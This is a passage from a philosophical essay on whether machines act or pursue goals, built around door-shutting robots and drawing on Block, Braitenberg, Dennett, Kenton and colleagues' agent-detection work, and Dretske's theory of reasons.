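In 1981, Block described a machine meant to pass a Turing test of fixed length using only replies written in advance. A large team of programmers goes through every sentence the judge might open with and writes one sensible reply to each. They then do the same for everything the judge might say next, and so on until they have covered the full length of the test. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. During the test, the machine finds the stored conversation that matches the one so far and types out the next reply.

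If the judge can choose from 10,000 sentences at each turn, one exchange requires 10⁴ replies. A second exchange requires 10⁴ × 10⁴ = 10⁸, because each of the first 10,000 branches divides into 10,000 more. After ten exchanges, there are (10⁴)¹⁰ = 10⁴⁰ paths through the table. If eight billion people each wrote one reply per second, they would need about 4 × 10²² years, which is nearly three trillion times the age of the universe. A real conversation would require a far larger table. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's test might use 100 of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

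None of this worries Block, because he is attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine would have that capacity. If it would still have "the intelligence of a toaster", as he puts it, the claim is false, even if nobody could ever build the machine. When the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers has already thought of it as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that someone else thinks up. But the person at the other end of a radio hears the questions, whereas the programmers finished before the judge typed anything. Ben is like the person on the radio, and the engineer with the timer is like the programmers.

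Block argues that a table could control a robot too, as long as the robot's sensors can distinguish only a finite number of inputs. Even a camera that sees only a ten-by-ten grid of dots, each black or white, can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, or about 10³⁰, and the programmers would have to list a movement for every possible sequence of them. The robot would go round the chair, and it would stop for a hand in the doorway if the programmers had chosen that response. The tests that revealed the recording would therefore not reveal the table, even though someone had written down every movement of both robots in advance.

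Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because all it does is find a match and print what comes next, not because its replies are really someone else's. He argues in a footnote that if a machine just like it came together by cosmic accident, it would be just as unintelligent, even though nobody would have thought of any of its replies. For the same reason, he doesn't think that the intelligence of every designed machine belongs to its designers. If they built in general ways of learning and solving problems, the machine's intelligence would be its own, as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it.

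Not everyone accepts that the case shows this. Pelczar, who thinks that anything that responds as a thinker would is a thinker, would call the machine intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees with Block that it isn't, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. One possible difference from a person's behaviour is that a table for ten exchanges has no answer at the eleventh. Block replies that people can't go on for ever either, because they die. You might object that death cuts short an ability that would otherwise have continued, whereas the table has run out of answers. But to explain that difference, you have to describe the mechanisms that produce the answers, and Block's point was that those mechanisms matter.

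Block's conclusion is about intelligence, by which he means having any thought or reason at all. Applying it to agency requires another premise. He describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones certainly moves the pieces on purpose, even though the brilliance of his play comes from the grandmasters. So something can act while relying entirely on someone else's intelligence for what it does.

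Unlike Jones, though, the table has no thoughts of its own. If a movement is an action only when the agent's own beliefs and desires cause it, as Davidson held, then a robot run by a table never acts. In a later essay, Block gives an example that supports this premise. The same series of motions might be throwing given one mental cause, and a dance to get the ants off given another. With no mental cause, the motions would presumably be neither. But someone who counts bacteria as agents doesn't think that action requires thought, and could accept everything Block says about the toaster without deciding whether the robot shut the door.

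### A toy car with a notched disk

Many simpler machines fall between a recording and Oscar. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich describes a series of them based on a child's wind-up car. The car came with plastic disks that fitted over a rotating spindle. A lever turned the wheels whenever it dropped into a notch on the disk's edge, so each disk produced a different route. Berkich is replying to an argument by Lynne Rudder Baker, which he thinks treats every machine as a more complicated version of this car, with no information except what its programmer supplied.

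In the original toy, whoever cut the notches in each disk decided every turn the car would make. The child chose the route by picking a disk, and a table leg in the way could stop the car but not redirect it.

Berkich then imagines a car with an echo-locator on the front and a disk that notches itself when there is an obstacle ahead. When the car turns at a table leg, nobody has chosen that particular turn. The maker decided that the car turns when something is close, and the position of the table leg determines where. But the car doesn't deserve much credit for the turn either, because the maker has in effect written a lookup table with two rows, one for when there is an obstacle and one for when there isn't. Berkich is right that the car now gets information that its maker didn't supply, but a doorbell does too, so this doesn't add much to the car's credit.

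Someone still has to give the next car a destination, but the car adjusts its own notches according to whether it is getting closer or farther away. If it now turns left at the fridge, this is because it turned right on earlier runs and ended up farther away. Nobody had to know that left was better. This car is much more like the robot that learned to push half-open doors, and it is the first in the series that would find its way to a place its maker had never seen.

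In the fourth version, the car starts with a collection of disks and tries them out. If a disk leaves the car stuck against an obstacle, the car throws it away; otherwise, the car may use it as a template for new ones. This stands for genetic algorithms, in which programs mutate and only the successful ones survive. People can produce a program this way without knowing how it works, and Berkich says that strictly speaking such a program has no programmer. Although somebody decided how the copies would vary and what would count as failure, nobody chose the notches.

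The car need not have chosen them. While a disk is on the spindle, it controls the wheels as rigidly as in the original toy. If someone moves the sofa, the car drives straight into it and loses the disk only afterwards. On any one run, the car is replaying a recording that nobody made. Like Block's accidental machine, it shows that a machine's behaviour can have no author and still not be something the machine does. The results of earlier runs influence which disks survive, so the case for agency is better if we consider the car and its whole stock of disks over several weeks. But that doesn't help us decide whether the car acted when it hit the sofa.

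The last case is a disk that makes other disks. Berkich says that here too there is in a real sense no programmer, since the programmer may be unable to predict what the new programs will be. Whether that is right depends on what goes into the new disks. Suppose that the first disk cuts the second according to a formula, the second cuts the third, and nothing in the room has any effect. Then whoever cut the first disk determined all the routes, even if she has no idea what they are. In Berkich's version, the new disks can also incorporate information about obstacles and pathways, so the route depends on what the car has met along the way as well as on the first disk.

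### What "programmed" can mean

After the accident, the engineer might say that the robot was only doing what it was programmed to do. If she means that someone specified this particular push, her description fits both the recording and the robot with a movement listed for every picture. In that sense, being programmed counts against agency, because the movement had already been fully matched to the circumstances before the robot moved. Even then, the objection is less that a person specified the push than that the robot had so little left to do. The pianist also follows someone else's instructions, but her own wants and beliefs explain why she follows them and when she will stop. With the recording, a complete account of the robot's part in the push would mention only the stored commands and the machinery that carries them out.

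She might mean only that the robot's behaviour follows from its construction and whatever happens to it. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously act on, from laws of behaviour. Stopping at red lights is a rule of conduct, while it is a law of behaviour that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People have no complete set of rules of conduct, but Turing thought it was harder to be sure that no complete set of laws governs what they do. If being subject to such laws is enough to be programmed, then people may be programmed as well, and calling a robot programmed gives us no special reason to deny that it acts.

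Or she might mean that she wrote the procedure by which the robot learned what to do. The robot could still be acting. If a built-in way of learning ruled out action, children wouldn't act either, since they are born with brains that learn in a certain way. Having written the procedure may still matter to responsibility. An engineer who trains a robot near people's hands has to think about what it might learn, and not having written a rule about half-open doors doesn't excuse her.

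Although nobody wrote the trained robot's behaviour in advance, the robot may not be acting. A month of rewards and punishments may have left it with only a reflex, so that a half-open door sets off a push the way a tap below the knee sets off a kick. In that case, the robot might push the door without trying to do anything.

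## Whether the robot is pursuing a goal

Two robots of the same model face the same half-open door. In the reflex robot, a sensor detects the edge of the door and triggers a fixed push of two seconds at full power to the wheels. The correcting robot measures the gap and keeps driving and steering until it closes. Under ordinary conditions, both robots take the same path across the carpet and shut the door, crushing two fingers caught in it.

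We can tell the two robots apart by putting a chair in the way. The reflex robot drives into the chair, stays there until its two seconds are up, and stops. The correcting robot goes round the chair and pushes the door from another angle, and if the door bounces back off a shoe, it pushes again. We would naturally say that the correcting robot is trying to shut the door. If it really is trying, we have some reason to think that it acts, and perhaps that it acts intentionally, but not yet that it can be blamed for what it does.

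### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between how things are and how they are meant to be. The two men and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth then published a short theory of purpose, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943).

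In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow classified an object's behaviour by its inputs and outputs, deliberately ignoring its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed towards a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to something else. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and used negative feedback to make the idea more precise. In negative feedback, an object's distance from its goal at each moment controls what it does next.

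Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the example of a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. Signals from the target ship steer it, so it turns when the ship turns. They contrasted it with a clock, which was designed for a purpose but doesn't move towards any final condition. A gun isn't purposeful in itself either, because people can fire it at random as well as for a purpose. They thus distinguished the purpose someone has for a machine from a purpose in how the machine works.

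Feedback can also make errors grow if the robot overcorrects. Suppose the correcting robot is 10 centimetres to the left of its line, and it responds to any error by moving back two and a half times that distance. It ends up 15 centimetres to the right, then 22.5 to the left, then almost 34 to the right, and it misses the door. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes a similar problem in patients with damage to the cerebellum. When they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

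The account in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" fits the correcting robot well, but quick movements are harder for it to explain. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to guide the strike once it has begun. The paper still calls the strike purposeful and says that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time", which presumably includes the moment before the strike. By that standard, the reflex robot may be pursuing a goal too, since the edge of the door set off its push. People also often act too quickly to correct themselves. If Anna slaps the door shut, she acts, even if she couldn't have stopped her hand halfway.

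The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly everything in the theory. It defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a motionless object would therefore be behaving whenever other things moved around it. He also imagined a ship pulling a torpedo along by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. The rope corrects the torpedo whenever it drifts, and the torpedo eventually hits the ship, but it isn't seeking anything.

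The 1943 paper contains a partial answer, because it counts behaviour as purposeful only if the object supplies the energy, and here the ship supplies it. But if we give the torpedo an engine and use the rope only to steer, the defender has to explain why a tug on a rope is different from a sound that turns a rudder. The obvious answer is that the torpedo detects the sound and uses it, but that is a claim about the torpedo's insides, which the paper excludes from its analysis.

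Taylor himself held that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief, which the agent may never have noticed, that the behaviour will help bring it about. This view easily accounts for goals that don't exist. A person can spend an hour looking for a key that fell down a drain last week. Because no signals come from the key, the feedback theory needs some other final condition for her search.

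In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected "emphatically" to almost everything in their earlier paper. They asked him to consider a car that chases a man down a road to run him over. Would our analysis of the car's behaviour be importantly different, they asked, if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver?

Whether the robot is pursuing a goal may not matter if we want to know which way the man should jump, but it matters a great deal if we want to know who is trying to kill him. When Ben drives the robot with a joystick, its path also responds to its distance from the door, but Ben makes the corrections. Someone who looks only at the path will find the same purpose in Ben's robot as in the robot that corrects its own course.

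Feedback is also very common. *The Things We Do* uses the example of a flush toilet, which needs a certain amount of water for each flush. A float rises with the water and closes the valve when the tank is full. If the tank leaks, it refills. One could accept that a toilet pursues the goal of a full tank, but then pursuing a goal is much less than acting. Or one could say that real goals require more than feedback, and try to say what else they require.

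### Four ways to wire a vehicle

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg imagined simple machines and described them in deliberately psychological language. The first has one temperature sensor wired to one wheel. The warmer the sensor gets, the faster the wheel turns, so the vehicle speeds up in warm places and slows down in cold ones. Friction occasionally turns it off its straight path. An onlooker might think it restless, or fond of the cold.

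The next vehicles have a light sensor at each front corner and a wheel at each back corner. Suppose each wheel turns at a speed in metres per second equal to the reading it receives, and a lamp ahead and to the left makes the left sensor read 0.8 and the right sensor 0.4. If the wires run straight back, the left wheel turns at 0.8 and the right wheel at 0.4. The faster left wheel swings the vehicle to the right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the speeds are swapped and the vehicle swings to the left, towards the lamp.

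In both cases the vehicle moves forward at an average of 0.6 metres per second. If the wheels are half a metre apart, it turns at (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.8 radians per second, or about 46 degrees per second. Crossing the wires changes only the direction of the turn.

Braitenberg also considered wires that slow a wheel down when the light gets brighter. If we set each wheel's speed to 1 minus the reading, there are four possibilities:

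| Wires | Effect of light | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turn | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Speeds wheel up | 0.8 | 0.4 | Away from lamp | Fear |
| Crossed | Speeds wheel up | 0.4 | 0.8 | Towards lamp | Aggression |
| Straight | Slows wheel down | 0.2 | 0.6 | Towards lamp | Love |
| Crossed | Slows wheel down | 0.6 | 0.2 | Away from lamp | Exploration |

The "aggressive" vehicle speeds up as it approaches the lamp and crashes into it, while the "loving" one slows down and stops nearby. If a lamp stood behind the office door, the aggressive vehicle could hit the door hard enough to shut it on someone's fingers. A witness might well say that it charged, but it differs from the loving vehicle only in which wheel each wire goes to and whether light speeds the wheels up or slows them down.

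Watching a robot for longer may help show whether it is pursuing a goal. If the lamp is directly in front of the "frightened" vehicle, both sensors give the same reading and the vehicle drives straight at the lamp. This is hard to explain as fear but follows easily from the wiring. The observer's mistake was to attribute a motive that fit the movements she had seen, when a far simpler cause would also produce them.

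The aggressive vehicle still has a purpose by the 1943 standard, because it turns until it faces the lamp and turns again if someone moves the lamp. But Braitenberg's cases count against inferring from this behaviour that the vehicle is angry with the lamp, or that it wants to reach the lamp, if wanting involves more than heading there.

### The robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander's 2011 post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* is meant to show that even a modest description of a robot in terms of goals can be wrong. The robot in the post rolls forward, sweeping its camera from side to side. When the amount of blue in the picture passes a threshold, it stops, fires a laser at the blue area and moves on. Anyone watching would conclude that its goal is to reduce the number of blue objects.

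Alexander then has a grey projector cast a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and shoots repeatedly at the hologram, without effect. If someone covers its camera with a lens that swaps blue and yellow, the robot does not try to stop them, and then shoots at yellow things. A robot that wanted less blue would destroy the projector and get rid of the lens.

To test whether the robot is just too stupid to see what would help, Alexander gives it a module with human-level intelligence that can watch what the robot does but can't access its code. The module learns exactly how hologram projectors work, and might even be ashamed of shooting at yellow things, but the robot carries on as before. Alexander concludes that it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The government department that ordered the robot may have had the goal of reducing blue, but the robot never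 had that goal.

One reply is that the robot has a narrower goal, such as shooting at whatever registers as blue in its camera. Alexander compares this to overfitting, in which someone bends a curve through every data point but can't use it to predict new ones. The comparison is fair, because if we revise the goal after every surprise until it matches the program, we learn nothing from it that we couldn't learn from the program. For example, we could then say that the reflex robot has the goal of running its wheels for two seconds whenever it detects the edge of a door.

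Most of the debate under the post was about a different robot, which Wei Dai proposed. It makes the same movements, but it represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and prefers outcomes with fewer blue cells. Dai asked what this robot wants, given that the world isn't a grid of coloured cells. One commenter answered that it wants to see less blue in its grid, and could achieve this equally well by altering its camera. Another said the robot picks whatever action would leave the fewest blue cells according to its current model.

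The second answer fits Dai's description better. The robot's model includes what the laser does to cells but nothing about its camera, so altering the camera isn't an option it could prefer. It does have a narrower goal, because it compares predicted outcomes and uses the comparison to choose where to shoot. Alexander's robot could destroy the same blue objects in the same order, but nothing inside it ranks outcomes, so attributing a narrower goal to it only saves the word "goal".

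In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit are more willing to count simple machines as agents. They describe a small robot that moves around a table top with cylinders on it. When the robot detects a cylinder lying on its side, it goes over and sets the cylinder upright. List and Pettit count the robot as a very simple agent because it has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act to make the first match the second.

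To an observer, this robot behaves much like Alexander's. Each scans its surroundings, detects a certain kind of thing and acts on it. Suppose we project a hologram of a fallen cylinder onto the table, and the robot's arm repeatedly closes on nothing. List and Pettit could say that the robot has a false belief about a cylinder, since a simple agent can be wrong and can fail. Alexander could say that it was only following the rule "if you detect a fallen cylinder, close the arm and lift".

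More trials would help to decide between them. If the cylinder keeps falling because one end is uneven, the robot might try standing it on the other end. If the robot's arm is too short, it might go round to the other side. If it does these things, there is some reason to think it is trying to get cylinders upright and not just to make lifting movements. List and Pettit's description doesn't settle how their robot would respond, so it is hard to say whether it belongs with Dai's robot or with Alexander's.

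### Predicting a thing by its goals

Daniel Dennett would have worried less about what is inside the robot. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of physics and what we know about a thing's material. We take the design stance when we assume it will work as its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires.

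Dennett held that if the intentional stance predicts something's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, there is no further question of whether it really has beliefs and desires. This doesn't make everything a believer. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there doesn't help us predict its behaviour, because we already knew that it would stay still. The stance is much more useful with a good chess program. Few people could predict the program's next move from its circuits, but a strong player can often do so by asking which move would be best.

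By this standard, the correcting robot is plausibly pursuing a goal. Someone who assumes that it wants the door shut can predict, without knowing anything about its motors, that it will go round the chair, push again if the door bounces back, and stop when the latch clicks. The same assumption about the reflex robot gives a wrong prediction when a chair is in the way.

The main reply is that successful prediction doesn't guarantee that the behaviour has the right kind of cause. Someone taking the intentional stance could perfectly predict a robot run by Block's table of stored responses, but according to the causal theory of action, the robot never acts. A defender of Dennett can answer that nobody could build such a table, so any real machine that copes with so many situations must work out its responses in some way that needs less storage. Working them out that way might be all we ever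 meant by having goals.

This is a good answer to whether an actual robot has goals at all, but a weaker answer to which goal it acted on. When Anna wants both to stop the draught and to hurt the man in the doorway, predicting that she will shut the door doesn't tell us which desire moved her. A defender of Dennett could consider what she would have done if there had been no draught. But that reply relies mostly on what she would have done in other circumstances, and those facts have causes inside her.

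### The probability that something is an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer watches a system and compares two kinds of explanation. According to the first, it is a device, which maps what it has just sensed and done to its next movement. According to the second, it is an agent, which mostly chooses the best available movement for reaching some goal. The observer starts by giving the two equal probability and then applies Bayes' rule, so that

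P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route round the chair has a probability of 0.0018 if the robot is an agent and 0.0002 if it is a device. An observer who initially thought the two were equally likely would now give the robot a probability of 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.0002) = 0.9 of being an agent. Both likelihoods are tiny because any particular route is unlikely, but the result depends only on their ratio and the observer's initial belief. An observer who began by thinking that one robot in ten is an agent would get (0.1 × 0.0018) / (0.1 × 0.0018 + 0.9 × 0.0002) = 0.5 from the same route.

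The three authors tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, an agent was about 940 times as likely as a device. In a third run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The calculation still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one, because the blue balloon was so hard to reach that simple reactions were unlikely to get the triangle there.

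In one of their trials, whether the triangle looked more like an agent or a device depended on what the observer assumed about agents. The triangle headed for one balloon, changed course before reaching it and went to another. An observer who assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout could explain this path much better by treating the triangle as a device, while one who allowed for an occasional change of mind could explain the same path much better by treating it as an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of result, since they say the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows.

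They also accept that something can be an agent by this test even if it only reacts. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws explain that without mentioning a goal. A thermostat is about as easy to describe either way.

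The method can't distinguish the reflex robot from the correcting robot on an ordinary morning, because it must give the same probability to two robots that sense and do the same things. The observer needs to see the robots with the chair in the way, or know what they would do if it were there.

### Changing what the movements do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. They criticise the earlier test for considering only what a system actually does. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it wouldn't do anything different if the pipe were wider. They also note that when a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is already so short to describe that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description.

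Their main example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and can head left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

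and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. A mouse that is after the cheese should head right.

So far, a mouse that always heads right would behave the same way. Now the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and gives the mouse enough attempts to learn about the change. This swaps the chances of reaching the cheese by heading left and by heading right, so a mouse that is after the cheese switches to heading left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. If both things change at once, it should go back to heading right, because its chance of reaching the cheese that way is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.70. A preference for one side is hard to reconcile with all this behaviour.

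Kenton and colleagues also have a way to tell a goal from a means to it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop caring how slippery the ice is. We could use the same test in the office. Suppose a window is broken, so shutting the door no longer stops the draught. If the robot stops trying to shut the door once it learns this, its goal was probably to stop the draught.

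This test is harder to pass than the feedback test. If the office door were rehung so that a push opened it and a pull shut it, the correcting robot would detect a gap, push, detect a wider gap and push harder. It corrected its course round the chair, but its rule for closing gaps is fixed, even when it widens the gap. A robot that gave up pushing after a few failures and tried pulling would pass. So would Berkich's toy car that adjusts its notches according to whether it is getting closer to its destination, if someone reversed its steering and gave it a few runs to recover.

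A thermostat fails for the same reason as the correcting robot. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat most systems trained by reward (reinforcement learning) the same way, because the training process adapts to what actions do but the finished system usually doesn't. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them, which is close to what Alexander said about the government department and its robot.

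A commenter on Alexander's post had already suggested that the blue-shooting robot has no goal because its decisions don't depend on how they would affect the future. Kenton and colleagues turned much the same idea into experiments that could be run, at least on software.

The test may not get every case right. A person who has lost the ability to form new memories might go on pushing the rehung door all afternoon, and she would still be trying to shut it. We could say that she would adapt if we explained the change to her, but that relies on her understanding of language, not on her learning from what happens. The definition also doesn't specify how long a robot can take to adapt. A robot that starts pulling after three failures passes, and one that would need ten thousand years of failures presumably doesn't, but there is no stated limit between them.

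### Does it depend on who is looking?

Kenton and colleagues admit that the result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If she records the door but not the draught, a robot that is trying to stop the draught will appear to have a shut door as its goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They take four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, being the source of its own actions, having a goal, and adapting to pursue it. They argue that applying any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

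Behaviour alone does not settle whether a robot is pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The same problem arises mathematically when we try to infer what a system values from its behaviour. We can always suppose that it values every outcome at zero, since every choice is then equally good and whatever the system does is optimal. To rule out such explanations, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful ones.

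Their argument about adaptation also helps explain why the correcting robot gets different verdicts. The robot changes its movements when the chair moves, and Rosenblueth and colleagues in effect counted that as adapting. Kenton and colleagues count only changes in the rule that connects what the robot senses to what it does, and that rule never changes.

The choice need not be arbitrary in practice, although Abel and colleagues call it arbitrary. Someone wondering whether a chair will keep the robot away from the door needs to know about the robot's movements, while someone planning to rehang the door needs to know whether the robot's rule will change. Once we have settled on one of these questions, the answer depends on how the robot is built, not on our point of view.

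*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depended on a frame of reference, it would be a property of a perspective rather than of the system, and so would not be objective. The paper instead sorts systems into three ordered classes by how they process information from outside, with genuine agency possible only in the highest. But a property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and both facts are objective. Abel and colleagues would, however, have to give up the idea that "is it an agent?" has one answer before the question is specified further.

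*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more pessimistic, holding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Looking at a system's mechanisms doesn't solve the problem, it argues, because we still have to decide which mechanisms count as a goal. This is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to find the goal of shutting the door by examining the robot's parts. It is less damaging to the claim that two particular robots differ, since we can say that one goes round chairs and the other doesn't without agreeing on a definition of a goal.

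*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a system's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 0 means random performance and 1 means full use. Suppose a door robot with a poor camera could shut at most 70 doors out of 100, and it shuts 55. If a robot moving at random would shut 10, the door robot's score is (55 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 0.75. The score doesn't count clumsiness as a lack of effort. But the experimenter chooses the task, so a robot pursuing some other goal will get a low score.

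Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, recommend testing AI agents the way scientists test animals, by disturbing their surroundings and interpreting how they respond, instead of checking only whether they succeed. The robot cases support this, because the reflex robot and the correcting robot succeed equally often until someone moves a chair. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to examine a system's internals as well, since a system with the wrong goal may behave well because doing so happens to serve that goal.

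*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) starts from the definition by Kenton and colleagues but adds a substantial requirement, that an agent be able to represent how its actions are related to their outcomes. A robot could learn by trial and error to pull the rehung door, because failed pushes make pushing less likely, without representing the door or what a pull would do.

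## Whether what the robot represents explains what it does

Two robots have the same circuits and camera. In each one, a detector comes on when the robot faces an open door, and current from the detector drives the wheels forward until the door shuts. In the wired robot, an engineer set the strength of the connection between detector and wheels by hand. In the trained robot, she left it at zero and let the robot drive about for a month, pushing on walls, desks and doors more or less at random. Whenever a door shut, a reward signal strengthened the connection between the detectors that were on and the movement the wheels had just made. Then she switched the learning off. The robots now match part for part, and each shuts the door even when someone's fingers are in the way.

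These robots would respond identically if someone put a chair in the way or rehung the door, so such tests can't tell them apart. But on the theory of the American philosopher Fred Dretske, only the trained robot could be shutting the door for a reason. If he is right, two robots can be exactly alike now, yet only one of them is acting, because their histories differ.

### Triggering and structuring causes

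Dretske's theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates it with his thermostat, which turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, because it sets the process off. The structuring cause is the earlier event of somebody connecting the thermostat to the heater, which explains why it turns on the heater and not the washing machine. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) applies the distinction to a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming structure it.

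Dretske thought that when we ask why someone did something, we want a structuring cause. He identified behaviour with a process in which something inside an agent causes a movement. The cause has to be inside, because otherwise the agent has done nothing. Grundy (1991), in *Making a Thinking Robot*, gives Dretske's example of a child who picks up a dead bee and gets its stinger in her finger. The bee didn't sting her. Anna's sneeze has an internal cause but isn't an action, so Dretske required the internal cause of an action to be the agent's reasons.

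On this view, raising your arm is a state of your brain making your arm go up. To explain why you raised it, we have to explain why that state produces that movement. A neuroscientist could list every nerve signal that triggered the movement without explaining this. So your reasons could explain why you raised your arm even if nerve signals explain what triggered the movement.

### The soprano's words

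Suppose a soprano sings a plea for mercy on a very high note, and a glass breaks. Her words mean something, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant nothing. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes this example of Dretske's to show that he thought a theory of reasons had to explain how the meaning itself makes a difference to the movement, not just how something with a meaning causes it.

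The robots seem to raise the same problem as the soprano. When the detector comes on, it signals an open door, but it drives the wheels because of its current. A detector that signalled a cat and sent out the same current would drive them just as well. The same problem may arise for people. If Anna's belief that there is a draught is a state of her brain, it presumably moves her arm by electricity and chemistry, whatever the belief is about.

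*It Is What You Think* (Lalor 1997) rejects this worry, arguing that a state's meaning can contribute to its effects even if the state could have had the same effects without that meaning. Dretske took the worry more seriously. He accepted that meaning does nothing when the detector triggers the push, but thought it could still be a structuring cause.

In the trained robot, the detector gained control of the wheels because it was on when doors were open. If it had come on for cats, pushing at those moments would rarely have shut a door, and the connection would have stayed weak. What the detector signals therefore helps to explain why it now drives the wheels. Dretske's conditions for an action, as Butlin (2022) sets them out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, are these:

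1. Some internal state of the system goes along with a feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes along with that feature.

An output is then an action if the state causes it in the way that learning established. Butlin's example is a bird that pecks at various things, finds red pellets tasty and learns to eat them. Its visual system already had a state that occurred when red pellets were in view, and learning made that state cause pecking. Dretske would say the bird now thinks that there are red pellets in front of it.

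He needed learning for another reason as well. A belief can be false, but what he called an indicator can't be. By his definition, a state indicates an open door only if, in normal background conditions, the probability of an open door given that state is 1. Once learning has put the detector in charge of the wheels because of what it indicates, the detector has the function of indicating open doors, and it can fail at this, as a heart can fail to pump. If someone hangs up a life-size poster of an open door, the trained robot will charge at it, and we can say that it wrongly represents the poster as a door. (A probability of 1 is a lot to ask. One such poster during the month of training might have spoiled everything, and Butlin's version asks only for a correlation.)

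Dretske's account of desire is simpler. A basic desire for something is a tendency to build links to whatever movements bring it about. The robot's tendency to strengthen connections when a door clicks shut would be its desire for shut doors. The robot would then have both the belief and the desire that Davidson's theory requires.

Ludwig argues that the detector's meaning can't explain why it controls the wheels, because the detector acquires its function only when it gains that control. It gained control because it used to come on when doors were open. A defender might answer that when we cite the robot's belief, we refer indirectly to this past correlation. Ludwig replies that it would then be mysterious why we mention beliefs at all, when we could mention the correlation. This is a serious problem for the claim that representations explain behaviour. It is less of a problem for the contrast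 between the robots, because the past correlation, whatever we call it, shaped the trained robot without anyone having to notice it.

### Thermostats, flowers and birds

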